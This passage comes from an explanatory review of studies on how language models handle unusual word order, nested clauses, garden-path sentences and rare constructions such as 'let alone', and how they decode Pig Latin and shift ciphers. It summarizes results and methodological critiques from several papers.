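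"The onion chopped the chef" belongs in the second row of the 2 × 2 design, with canonical order and an implausible event. BERT and GPT-2 contained the information needed to interpret such sentences correctly. Papadimitriou and colleagues did not test fronted sentences.

In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), newer models answered questions by combining two facts, and shuffling the words of both facts also had little effect on their answers. The paper suggests that the models may have matched words between the facts and the question, or may have restored the order internally. Only sentences that still make sense when the roles are swapped, like the one about the nurse and the pilot, could show which explanation is right.

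Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, looked for the cause of this tolerance in attention, the part of a model that decides how much each earlier word should influence the current one. Attention computes a score for each earlier word, and the score could in principle depend on distance and content in some complicated joint way. In the Llama model they studied, it came close to a simple sum:

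score ≈ *f*(*q*, distance) + *g*(*q*, *k*)

Here *q* is a list of numbers representing what information is relevant to the current word, and *k* is a list representing what information the earlier word contains. The sum had a correlation of 0.959 with the real scores. If a word moves a few places, the first term changes a little and the second stays the same, so the word keeps most of its influence.

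When Han and Ji moved 5% of the tokens by up to five places, the model's accuracy on questions about scientific papers fell from 42.5% to 42.3%. When they moved half of the tokens, it fell to 37.4%. Such questions rarely depend on which of two nouns is the subject, so these results don't show whether a model whose attention tolerates small changes of position would correctly interpret "The chef, the onion has chopped".

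### Clauses inside clauses

In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", the cat is the object of "chased" and comes before both the dog and the verb. Fronted sentences use the same order but are far less familiar than relative clauses like this one. Linguists call this structure center embedding because one clause sits in the middle of another. Embedding another clause in the same way makes the sentence harder without adding new grammar, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". Sentences with more than one level of embedding are very rare.

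Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on sentences with one to four levels of embedding. All the nouns named people and all the verbs were ones like "saw" and "likes", so every combination was plausible and the models couldn't use plausibility to find the answer. A level 1 item was "The teacher the student saw is happy", with the question "Who saw who?" GPT-4 answered every level 1 item correctly without seeing any examples first. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing object-first order directly.

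Without examples, GPT-4 did worse on deeper sentences. Its accuracy on the innermost clause was 50% at level 2 and 19.5% at level 4. With five worked examples, it rose to 100% and 84.5%. Hardt saw that GPT-4 might just be finding the verb and taking the two nouns immediately to its left. So he also asked about the next clause out, which requires skipping a verb and a noun. In "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", for example, the student hit the teacher. GPT-4 got 16.5% of these right at level 2 without examples and 99.5% with 25 examples. At level 4, its accuracy rose from zero to 84%.

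He then varied the length of the noun phrases, for example by changing "the teacher" to "the happy teacher", so that counting words would not work. With 15 examples, GPT-4 scored 95% at level 2, 100% at level 3 and 63.5% at level 4, so it probably wasn't counting words. But the examples always had the same depth as the test sentence, so GPT-4 could have learned a method that works only at that depth. Hardt calls it premature to conclude that GPT-4 has the unlimited competence that linguists attribute to human grammar.

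Scoring may also have affected some results, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected wording exactly. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.5% on level 1 sentences. Guessing in the right format should have scored higher, so much of its failure was probably due to formatting.

Hardt kept plausibility out of the test, but Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) varied it in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*. Their test, CenterBench, has 9,720 questions about 360 center-embedded sentences with one to six levels of embedding. Half the sentences are plausible. To make the other half implausible, they listed actions typical of each animal, occupation or vehicle and gave each noun the next noun's actions, so that mailmen prescribe medicine and bicycles orbit. The questions range from "What did the dog do?" to questions about the chain of events that led to an action.

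They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a chain of thought. The table gives Claude's accuracy on the easy questions, which ask who did what:

| Levels | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with thinking | Implausible, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
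| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

At level 1, scores on the two kinds of sentence are nearly equal, as they would be for a reader who parses the grammar. By level 6 they are 38 points apart, and thinking reduces the gap to less than 3. This suggests that, without thinking, Claude could work out the grammar of simple sentences but relied more on plausibility as the grammar got harder.

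The effect of plausibility varied by question type. Averaged over all questions and all three models without thinking, the gap at level 6 was only a little over 9 points. Plausibility made almost no difference to questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?" On questions about the consequences of a noun's involvement, the models scored slightly higher on implausible sentences (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers on these questions.

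The paired sentences also share their syntax but not their nouns and verbs, so they differ in more than plausibility. One plausible sentence at level 3 ends "hissed at saw caught died", while an implausible one ends "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared". The second is harder to divide into verbs, and "echolocate" doesn't normally take an object. Awkward verbs like these may account for some of Claude's 38-point gap. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that their change affects how often a sentence's words usually occur together, but regard this as part of plausibility. Swapping the roles of the same nouns, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did, would have been a cleaner comparison.

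Madhusudan and colleagues also contrast the models with people, who scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on plausible sentences at levels 1 to 4. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence. The rise from 39% to 72% is only six more correct answers out of 18, and the level 4 sentence may just have been easier than the level 3 one. This pilot is too small to show that people and models process the sentences differently.

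### Garden paths

A garden-path sentence leads the reader to a wrong interpretation that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer as the thing hunted and then find that "ran" needs a subject. The word order is ordinary, but the sentence tests whether a reader can give up a first guess about a noun's role, which fronting also requires.

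Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, used a 2 × 2 design. They compared garden-path sentences with reordered versions that don't mislead, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". In half the sentences, they replaced the deer with something a man is unlikely to hunt, such as a child. They asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" (or "the child"), and the right answer was always "no". They also tested verbs like "washed", which can mean washing oneself. Ten people answered each of 456 combinations of sentence and question.

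People got 95.4% of the simple control questions right ("Did the deer run into the woods?") but only 37.0% of the questions about actions such as hunting. Plausibility affected their answers more than sentence structure did. When the noun was a plausible object, the difference between garden-path and reordered sentences was not statistically significant. The models mostly showed the same pattern. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

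These scores are hard to interpret because, as Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, the accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily". The sentence doesn't state what the man hunted, and the deer is a good guess. A model that answers "yes" may have parsed the sentence correctly and then drawn a reasonable inference. This would fit the small effect that structure had on people, since they can draw the same inference from a reordered sentence that has no garden path.

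A second task avoids part of the problem. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models did this correctly for more than 90% of the reordered sentences, whatever the noun or verb, but all of them did worse on the garden-path versions. The inference that the man hunted the deer is equally plausible in both versions, so the sentence structure must have caused the difference.

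*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) extended the comparison to seven hard structures and 31 models. Each person read one sentence, shown one word every half second, and then had five seconds to answer one question. The models got the whole sentence at once and some worked examples, so their scores can't fairly be compared with the human scores. GPT-5's high-effort scores below were calculated by adding the reported gains to its low-effort scores.

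| Structure | Example | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject/object garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
| Noun/verb garden path | The complex houses married soldiers. | 18.5% | 45% | 81% |
| Several negatives | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | 28.0% | 83% | 82% |
| Embedded-clause garden path | The policeman saw the lights were off. | 29.7% | 45% | 92% |
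| Double center embedding | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | 32.3% | 98% | 98% |
| Two similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | 36.9% | 100% | 99% |
| Reduced-relative garden path | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |

GPT-5 answered nearly every question about double center embedding and similar nouns correctly even with little thinking, although both structures put an object before its subject and verb. Its low scores were on garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that nested clauses strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while garden paths require a reader to discard an interpretation. They leave this for later experiments to test. The doubt about "not necessarily" applies here too and may explain some of the low scores, since people got only 19.1% right even on the reordered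 version of the deer sentence.

To compare patterns of difficulty, they ranked the seven structures from hardest to easiest for people and for each model. The closest match was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, with a rank correlation of 0.93. For seven items the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (7 × 48)

Here *d* is the difference between a structure's two ranks. If there are no ties, 0.93 means that Σ*d*² is 4, which happens when the two lists are identical except for two pairs of neighbors that have swapped places. That is a close match, but it is the best result among 31 models, and the list has only seven items. The correlation also compares only the order of difficulty, so a model's ranking can match people's even if its scores are far higher.

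Each hard sentence had an easier version, and people did better on the easier one. Many models did the same, but the weakest often failed both versions and the strongest often got both right. With two similar nouns, for instance, every OpenAI model except GPT-4o did as well on the hard version as on the easy one. Amouyal and colleagues describe the models in between as in a "sweet spot" for resembling people. Under the 2 × 2 design, a reader who parses should score equally on easy and hard orders, so the strongest models' loss of the human pattern is a sign of better comprehension.

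### Models and brain scans

A model might answer correctly and still represent the meaning of a sentence quite differently from a person. *When word order matters*, a preprint that eLife published with its reviews, reports an experiment on this in which thirty people read 108 sentences in a high-resolution brain scanner. Some of the sentences used mostly the same words as others but in different roles, which changed the meaning.

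The study compared similarities, because researchers can't directly compare brain activity with a model's numbers. For each of the 5,778 possible pairs of its 108 sentences, it calculated how alike the two patterns of brain activity were and how alike the model's two representations were. A model scored high if the pairs that were similar in the brain were also similar in the model. Transformers, the type of model behind GPT-4 and its successors, matched the scans better than a method that ignores word order. But on the sentences designed to separate wording from meaning, they did worse than simpler models that explicitly record who did what to whom.

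The three reviewers had doubts about what this shows. One pointed out that the sentences still differed in vocabulary, and recommended pairs that use the same words, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". The authors replied that they had deliberately chosen more varied sentences. Another objection was that the study calculated similarity differently for different kinds of model, which can change the results a good deal. Reviewers also noticed that people's ratings of sentence similarity matched the scans poorly, and less well than some models did. The authors agreed that this was surprising.

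In their reply, the researchers claim that the brain's representations are more sensitive than the transformers' to who did what, at least for these sentences. They do not claim that transformers fail to encode syntax, and they accept a reviewer's point that a transformer matched the scans best when the comparison covered all the sentences.

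## Do models grasp the meaning of other rare constructions, or only their form?

Models can learn the form of a rare construction from surprisingly little text, but learning its meaning seems to take a larger model or far more training. In 2022 and 2024, models did badly on questions about the meaning of such constructions, but in 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 94% of the questions about one construction, "let alone".

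In construction grammar, a branch of linguistics, a construction pairs a form with a meaning. Ordinary grammar is enough to understand "The pilot, the nurse has thanked", because moving "the pilot" to the front doesn't change who thanked whom. But "I couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box" implies that the blue box is harder to lift, which neither "let" nor "alone" means. Linguists test models on such constructions because they are rare, have strict rules of form, and carry a meaning that the separate words don't supply.

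| Example | What the construction conveys | A near miss that speakers reject |
|---|---|---|
| a beautiful five days | The five days count as one unit | a five days |
| Happy though we were, we left. | We left despite being happy | Happy although we were, we left. |
| The better your syntax, the better your semantics. | As one improves, so does the other | The better your syntax, the good your semantics. |
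| It was so big that it fell over. | Its size made it fall | It was big that it fell over. |
| I couldn't lift the red box, let alone the blue box. | The blue box is harder to lift | I could lift the red box, let alone the blue box. |

### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally put a number before an adjective and use "a" only with singular nouns. "A beautiful five days" breaks both patterns, so a model that followed the most common patterns should reject it.

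Mahowald (2023), in *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 eight sentences labeled "good" or "bad" and then a new sentence to label, and used the probability of "good" as the rating. On a standard collection of sentences with known judgments, this method gave the accepted label 84% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another (86%). Both GPT-3 and people rated phrases like "a beautiful five days" as highly as the ordinary "five beautiful days", and gave lower ratings to broken versions such as "a five beautiful days".

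The construction also requires an adjective that can describe the group as a unit. "A blue five pencils" sounds wrong because "blue" can describe only the individual pencils. GPT-3 and the human raters both gave low ratings to phrases with color words and similar adjectives such as "round". This rule depends on what an adjective means, so GPT-3 had learned more than a permitted sequence of word types. But its ratings didn't always match people's. GPT-3 preferred "a mere beautiful five days" to "a beautiful mere five days", while people had no clear preference and linguists had claimed that the opposite order was better.

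### Learning a pattern that was never in the training text

GPT-3's training text may have contained many such phrases, and the model may have memorized some of them. To test whether a model can learn the construction without examples of it, Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small models from scratch. The training text had about 100 million words, an amount a person could plausibly hear or read while growing up. An automatic search found the construction in 2,448 of the text's 11.5 million utterances. They removed those utterances, repeated other text to keep the total the same, and trained new models on the result.

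They scored a phrase of *n* tokens like this:

score = (1/*n*) × log [P(phrase | preceding words) ÷ P(its words taken separately)]

The first probability comes from the trained model, and the second depends only on how common each word is. Dividing the first by the second keeps a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. Each test item had one correct phrase and four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". A model passed an item only if the correct phrase outscored all four.

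Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But a model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, which is a fairer baseline, and both groups of models scored above it. Meta's much larger Llama 2 passed 83%.

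The search might have missed some examples. It caught 17 out of 18 in a check by hand, and Misra and Mahowald took 300 as a generous upper limit on the number missed. They then replaced 300 of the real phrases with an ungrammatical pattern, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained new models on that text. If models could learn a pattern from 300 stray examples, these models should have learned the ungrammatical one unusually well, but their scores barely changed.

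The models also did not learn all word orders equally well. When Misra and Mahowald replaced all the real phrases with ones like "five beautiful a days", the resulting models passed only 37% of the tests on that pattern, even though it appeared about 2,400 times in their training data. Other models scored higher on a real construction that was absent from their training data.

Something else in ordinary English must have helped, and Misra and Mahowald looked for it by removing related phrases as well:

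- **Plural amounts treated as singular.** Removing phrases like "a few days" and "six months is a long time" made the unseen construction much less probable.
- **Adjectives after "a".** Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Evening out the two also lowered the scores considerably.
- **Similar phrases with "the".** Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, although they look the most like the missing construction.

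Removing an equally large random set of sentences caused smaller drops, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the larger ones. The second effect could come from simple statistics about neighboring words, since a program that only counted four-word sequences also showed it. But removing the amounts had almost no effect on that program, and a similar program passed none of the original tests. The small models seem to have learned that English can treat several days as a single thing, and to have applied this to a phrase they had never seen.

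When the construction did appear in training, models that saw it with many different adjectives and nouns gave higher scores to new examples than models that saw about as many examples with a narrower range of words. This is consistent with the models forming a general pattern, since a model that only memorized phrases would gain little from variety. All these experiments tested form, and none tested whether the models understood what "a beautiful five days" means.

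### Fronted phrases and shared machinery

"Happy though we were" is closer to the fronted sentences discussed earlier, because the speaker moves "happy" from its usual place after "were" to the front. Potts (2024), in *Characterizing English Preposing in PP constructions*, estimates that about 0.03% of sentences in books and web text contain this construction, compared with about 12% for restrictive relative clauses. The fronted word can also come from an embedded clause, as in "Happy though they said that we were", but in more than 7.6 billion sentences Potts found only 58 examples that crossed a clause boundary like this and three that crossed two.

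Potts tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers trained them only to predict text. The measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm (base 2) of a word's probability. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. After "Happy though we were", the word "with" is a natural continuation ("with the idea"). After "Though we were", a reader expects an adjective first, so "with" should be more surprising. A model that remembers the fronted "happy" should therefore show a clear difference:

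surprisal of "with" after "Happy though we were" − surprisal of "with" after "Though we were" < 0

The largest Pythia model showed this difference in all the conditions Potts tried, even when two clause boundaries separated "happy" from its usual place. It did less well on a companion test with phrases like "happy though we were happy", which should seem odd because the second "happy" fills a place that ought to be empty. The model gave the expected result in short sentences but not across the two boundaries, so it may have partly lost track of the fronted word.

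Potts also hid the word "though" and had BERT predict it. The construction permits only "though" and "as". BERT ranked "as" first in 30 of 33 short sentences, and "though" second in 25. It gave "although" a very low probability there, even though it preferred that word in the ordinary order ("although we were happy"). When the sentences had two extra clauses, most of the preference for "as" and "though" disappeared.

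Potts suggests that models and people learn the construction largely from more common ones that also leave a place empty. If so, a model might use some of the same internal components to process "Who did the nurse thank?", "the pilot who the nurse thanked" and "The pilot, the nurse thanked". Boguraev and colleagues looked for such shared components in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. While the model processed one sentence, they copied in part of its internal state from another and checked whether its predictions changed in the expected way. If a component taken from a question makes the model predict an empty place in a sentence like "The pilot, the nurse thanked", the two constructions share that component.

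*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) presents the result as evidence that seven constructions share a representation. Common constructions such as questions acted as "sources" and rare ones such as object fronting as "sinks", meaning that the model drew on what it had learned from the common forms to process the rare ones. This plausibly explains how a model could read a fronted sentence after seeing very few of them. It also makes Hardt's results on nested relative clauses more relevant to fronting than the difference in wording suggests.

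But the mechanism was only partly shared. Interventions worked better when both sentences were about living things or both were about objects, so the mechanism depended partly on the kinds of words involved. Expecting an empty place is also not enough for comprehension, because a reader must still work out what role the fronted phrase plays there.

### From form to meaning

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested whether BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, recognise the form of one construction and understand its meaning. To test form, they compared phrases such as "The harder the two cats fight", which can begin the construction, with phrases such as "The harder two fight the cats", which use the same words in a different order and normally can't. Simple classifiers could separate them using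 the models' internal representations from the third layer onwards. On a more varied set of real sentences, the classifiers were right at least 80% of the time from the middle layers on.

To test whether models understood the meaning, Weissweiler and colleagues had them fill in a blank. An item modeled on theirs would read: "The stronger you are, the faster you are. The weaker you are, the slower you are. Anna is stronger than Ben. Therefore, Anna is ___ than Ben." The second sentence ensures that "faster" and "slower" both appear, so a model can't succeed by copying the only candidate. The researchers also varied the order of the sentences and the names, and adjusted for any general preference for one adjective. No model did better than chance.

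However, the item tests both the construction and the ability to apply a general rule to two named people, which BERT-type models may have been unable to do in any wording. Replacing the first sentence with "If you are stronger, you are also faster" would show which of the two was too hard.

GPT-4 could follow instructions and answer questions directly, but it had trouble with another construction. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right …*, collected 323 sentences containing "so ... that". Sentences that look alike can differ in what causes what:

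| Sentence | Relation |
|---|---|
| I was so happy that I cried. | Happiness caused the crying |
| I was so happy that I was freed. | Being freed caused the happiness |
| I was so certain that I saw you. | Neither caused the other |

Removing "so" from "I was so happy that I cried" gives "I was happy that I cried", which doesn't follow from the original because it makes the crying the reason for the happiness. "I was happy that I was freed" does follow from "I was so happy that I was freed". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 got about 90% right when the shorter sentence followed and less than 10% when it didn't. A model that always answered "yes" would get 100% and 0%, so the models barely distinguished the two cases.

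The models also tended to infer causal links where there were none. For sentences like "I was so certain that I saw you", GPT-4 correctly denied a causal link only 15% of the time. It did better when it had to choose between two explanations, such as "I cried because I was happy" and "I was happy because I cried". It chose correctly for 55% of the sentences in which the adjective was the cause and 79% of those in which it was the effect. The correct option always came second when the adjective was the cause and first when it was the effect, so a preference for the first option may explain the gap. The average, 67%, is still above the 50% expected from guessing.

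In one of the harsher results, GPT-4 was given the sentence "It was not so big that it fell over" and asked whether the thing fell over. It gave the expected answer, "no", only 5% of the time. The scoring partly explains this, because "uncertain" was also an option and is defensible, since the thing might have fallen for another reason. However, Zhou and colleagues report that the models leaned toward "yes" whatever the sentence, which is harder to defend.

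GPT-4's grasp of the form was incomplete too. It rejected only 36% of ungrammatical sentences like "It was big that it fell over." Llama 2's internal representations held more information than its answers showed. A classifier trained on them separated the three kinds of sentence better than one trained only on which words each sentence contained. Both models date from 2023, so these scores don't describe the models of 2026.

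In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) combined the two lines of work by training small models on the same 100 million words that Misra and Mahowald used and testing form and meaning separately. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in those words. To test form, they made a change that should make a sentence with "let alone" unacceptable, but not one with "and". For example, changing "couldn't" to "could" makes "I couldn't lift the red box let alone the blue box" unacceptable, while "I could lift the red box and the blue box" is fine. A model passed if the change lowered the score it gave the sentence more with "let alone" than with "and", and if this held with the colors in either order. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

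| Test | Full training text | Without "let alone" and similar phrases | Without the word "alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a negative such as "couldn't" | 98.6% | 91.9% | 85.5% |
| Can't join two full clauses | 88.1% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Can't follow "It is ..." at the front | 96.5% | 93.7% | 5.0% |
| Meaning | 4.9% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

The middle column shows results for models trained on text from which Scivetti and colleagues had removed every sentence containing "let alone", "much less", "never mind" or "not to mention". The models still passed most tests of form, so here too they had learned the rules of a construction from other material. However, they needed to have seen the individual words in training. Removing "alone" from the training text destroyed their performance on two of the three tests.

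The 98.6% score on the test with "couldn't" is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on text without the words "let" or "alone" still passed 62.9% of those items. Scivetti and colleagues suspect that "and" is slightly unusual after a negative, which would let a model pass without having learned anything about "let alone".

The meaning test followed "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" with a sentence stating either that the black pair was more expensive, which fits, or that the red pair was, which doesn't. The small models had only tiny preferences between the two sentences and passed 4.9% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 25%, so they probably had a consistent bias, perhaps toward naming the colors in a particular order. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same material when it answered a question by choosing between the two sentences.

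Several differences could explain that gap. GPT-4.1 differs from the small models in size, amount of training text and training to follow instructions, and it was tested in a different format. Scivetti and colleagues chose scales such as price and weight so that the models would need little knowledge of the world. But their comparison sentences used "and", which doesn't indicate which pair costs more. A small model might also have failed with "I could afford the red sunglasses but not the black ones", which would mean that it had trouble with prices rather than with "let alone". The experiment does show that a model can score almost perfectly on form with no measurable grasp of meaning, and GPT-4.1's score shows that this is not a permanent limit on language models.

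### The case against o3-mini

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting, and later ran the prompts three more times with similar results. The model did well on the early questions, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". It then made mistakes of several kinds:

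- **Repeated words.** "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow": dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. With the invented word "glart" in place of "dog", o3-mini accepted versions with one and even three surplus words at the end.
- **Impossible comparisons.** It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means.
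- **A missing verb.** It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects and only two verbs.
- **Deliberate errors.** Asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a surreal but grammatical one. Asked to break a rule of its choice, it offered "Who did who see?", which is a possible English question.

In a list of 16 sentences, o3-mini rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also 3 of the 5 grammatical ones. In another list, it correctly labeled only one of ten borderline sentences "partially acceptable". Murphy and colleagues conclude that o3-mini can't reliably separate a sentence's structure from its meaning, and that more computing power won't readily fix this.

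The request for an ungrammatical sentence is the most informative item, because the instruction is clear and a person could satisfy it by listing random words. After the researchers pointed out its mistakes, o3-mini did produce ungrammatical sentences, but it still failed their more elaborate requests.

Other items are less convincing. Murphy and colleagues count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul could be a prize, such as a pet or a painting. Many people would probably reject it without thinking of that. Impossible comparisons are also well known to fool people, which is why linguists call them illusions. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had a small sample and no human scores for comparison. They also say that o3-mini's poor diagrams of sentence structure might reflect trouble with drawing.

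Many of the prompts asked for explanations or diagrams, which test knowledge about language more than the ability to understand it. Most fluent speakers can't draw a syntactic tree. Models can also be unreliable when they analyze language. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025), for example, a model confidently described constructions that don't exist. Results on such tasks also vary a lot between models. On the poster *Large language models and linguistic recursion*, OpenAI's o1-preview scores between 0.63 and 0.93 for drawing sentence trees, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 score about 0.3. The poster suggests that o1's chain of thought made the difference.

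Murphy and colleagues' examples are good evidence that o3-mini made surprising mistakes about grammar. Their larger claim, that more computing power won't solve the problem, is a prediction about later models, so tests of one small model from early 2025 can't show whether it is true. Giving the same 26 prompts to models from 2026 and to a group of people would be an easy first step in testing it.

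## How well do models read and write Pig Latin and simple ciphers without working step by step?

In 2023, when GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it could decode three of the 25 shift ciphers at least half the time and failed almost completely at the other 22. The three were the ones people write about most online. GPT-4 also read Pig Latin much better than it wrote it, and changing two letters in the rule cut its writing score by two thirds.

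These results come from McCoy and colleagues, who first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in 2024. Later models do much better on these tasks when they write out their steps, so the scores are out of date. They still show what a model relies on when it can't work step by step.

### Sentences, prompts and scoring

The experiments needed sentences that differed in probability and in as little else as possible. On June 16, 2023, McCoy and colleagues downloaded the 50 newest articles from Global Voices, an online news service, because the models were unlikely to have seen them. They used GPT-2 to find the most surprising token in each sentence and ranked the sentences by how surprising it was. For the high-probability set, they took the 100 least surprising sentences that had no grammatical errors, violence or unusual names.

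To make the medium-probability set, they hid one token of each sentence at a time and used RoBERTa to choose a replacement of the same length. To keep the replacement unlikely but not absurd, they excluded the most likely words, which together held 90% of RoBERTa's probability, and allowed only the words that came next, up to 95%. They generated 20 versions of each sentence and chose by hand the most surprising one that was still grammatical. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" To make the low-probability set, they shuffled all the words of each medium-probability sentence except the first and last.

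GPT-2 gave the three sets average log probabilities of −58, −86 and −145, where a lower number means less likely text. Their rot-13 versions were almost equally unlikely, at −303, −305 and −307, and all three sets had the same average length. If a model decodes one set better than another, the wording of the answer is the likely reason, because the coded texts hardly differ.

Each prompt explained the cipher, named the shift and gave one example ("Stay here!" and "Fgnl urer!") before the message. The software always chose the model's most probable next token, so the answers involved almost no randomness. The sentences averaged 99 characters, and an answer counted as correct only if every character matched, ignoring any quotation marks around it.

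### Three ciphers out of 25

GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences in rot-13 and 13% of the low-probability ones. It did worse on the low-probability sentences because it sometimes replaced the correct word with a more likely one, as its errors on the medium-probability set show. For example, when decoding "All escalation of functions had to be based on his focus", it wrote "conflicts" instead of "functions".

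McCoy and colleagues then encoded the high-probability sentences with every shift from 1 to 25:

| Shift | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 0% |
| 13 | 51% | 21% |
| Any other | under 3% | 0% |

The difficulty of the shifts can't explain this pattern. Every shift requires the same operation, and anyone who can undo rot-1 can undo rot-2 by doing it twice. If larger shifts were harder because they need more counting, the score for rot-2 would fall between those for rot-1 and rot-3.

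How often each shift appears online explains it better. After rot-13, the most common shifts are rot-1, the obvious example for explaining shift ciphers, and rot-3, which Julius Caesar used. To count how often each shift appears, McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, for phrases such as "Caesar cipher", "rot-13" and "the next letter in the alphabet". They then checked the results by hand and discarded references to a gene called ROT2 and a code for numbers called rot-5. They also tried searching for coded words, but found too many false matches. For example, shifting "stop" back by one letter gives "rsno", which is also an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

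By this count, rot-13 was about 60 times as common as rot-2. The count includes pages that mention a cipher without giving an example, from which a model would learn little. It also doesn't predict the order of GPT-4's top three. But the three ciphers GPT-4 could decode all had higher counts than the 22 it couldn't.

### Near misses and famous quotations

GPT-4's mistakes on rot-13 were usually small. McCoy and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The average was 3.4 for rot-13 and 68.4 for rot-10. A typical rot-13 error turned a question about "the independent filmmaking scene in Indonesia" into one about "the impending filmmaking scene in Indianapolis".

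The rot-10 answers were often unrelated to the message. Besides the lines from *Hamlet*, GPT-4 produced "We are what we repeatedly do", often credited to Aristotle, and "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with an ending about sheep. The Bayesian account predicts such answers when a model can't connect the code to English. A quotation is also easy to finish once begun, because the software always chose the most probable token, and after "To be or not" the next few words are close to certain.

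Still, GPT-4 wasn't ignoring the coded text. A shift cipher leaves word lengths and punctuation visible, and some of the failed answers follow them closely. This is one of its attempts at rot-8:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Jcb | bpqa | bqum, | bpmzm | uig | itaw | jm | ivwbpmz | zmiawv. |
| Message | But | this | time, | there | may | also | be | another | reason. |
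| GPT-4 | Say | what | you, | think | and | then | be | silent. | |

Six of GPT-4's eight words have the right length, and "be" is correct. The comma after "you" makes no sense in English but matches a comma in the code. Matching word lengths may also explain how the quotations began. "We are what" has the same word lengths as the start of the true message, "We are very", and "The quick" has the same lengths as "She never". These are only a few examples, which McCoy and colleagues chose because they were striking, but they suggest that GPT-4 was producing familiar English that fitted the message's word lengths and punctuation.

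### Why encoding was harder than decoding

GPT-4 scored 51% on decoding rot-13 but 21% on encoding it. GPT-3.5 also did better at decoding, scoring 21% versus 2%. Both directions use the same letter swaps, so the cipher can't explain these gaps. If anything, encoding should be easier, because people usually describe it as counting forward through the alphabet and decoding as counting backward.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that improbable output is a bigger obstacle for models than improbable input. Decoding turns improbable text into probable text, and encoding does the reverse. Encoding was harder for the models. If improbable input were the bigger obstacle, decoding would have been harder instead.

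There is a simpler explanation that they don't discuss, which is the length of the answer in tokens. The English sentences averaged 19.7 tokens and their rot-13 versions 46.4, because gibberish breaks into many small fragments. A longer answer has more places to go wrong. If a model gets each token right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of *n* tokens:

accuracy = *q*ⁿ

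GPT-4's decoding score of 51% implies that *q* is about 0.966. Applying the same *q* to 46.4 tokens predicts the encoding score:

| Model | Decoding, measured | Encoding, predicted from length | Encoding, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 20% | 21% |
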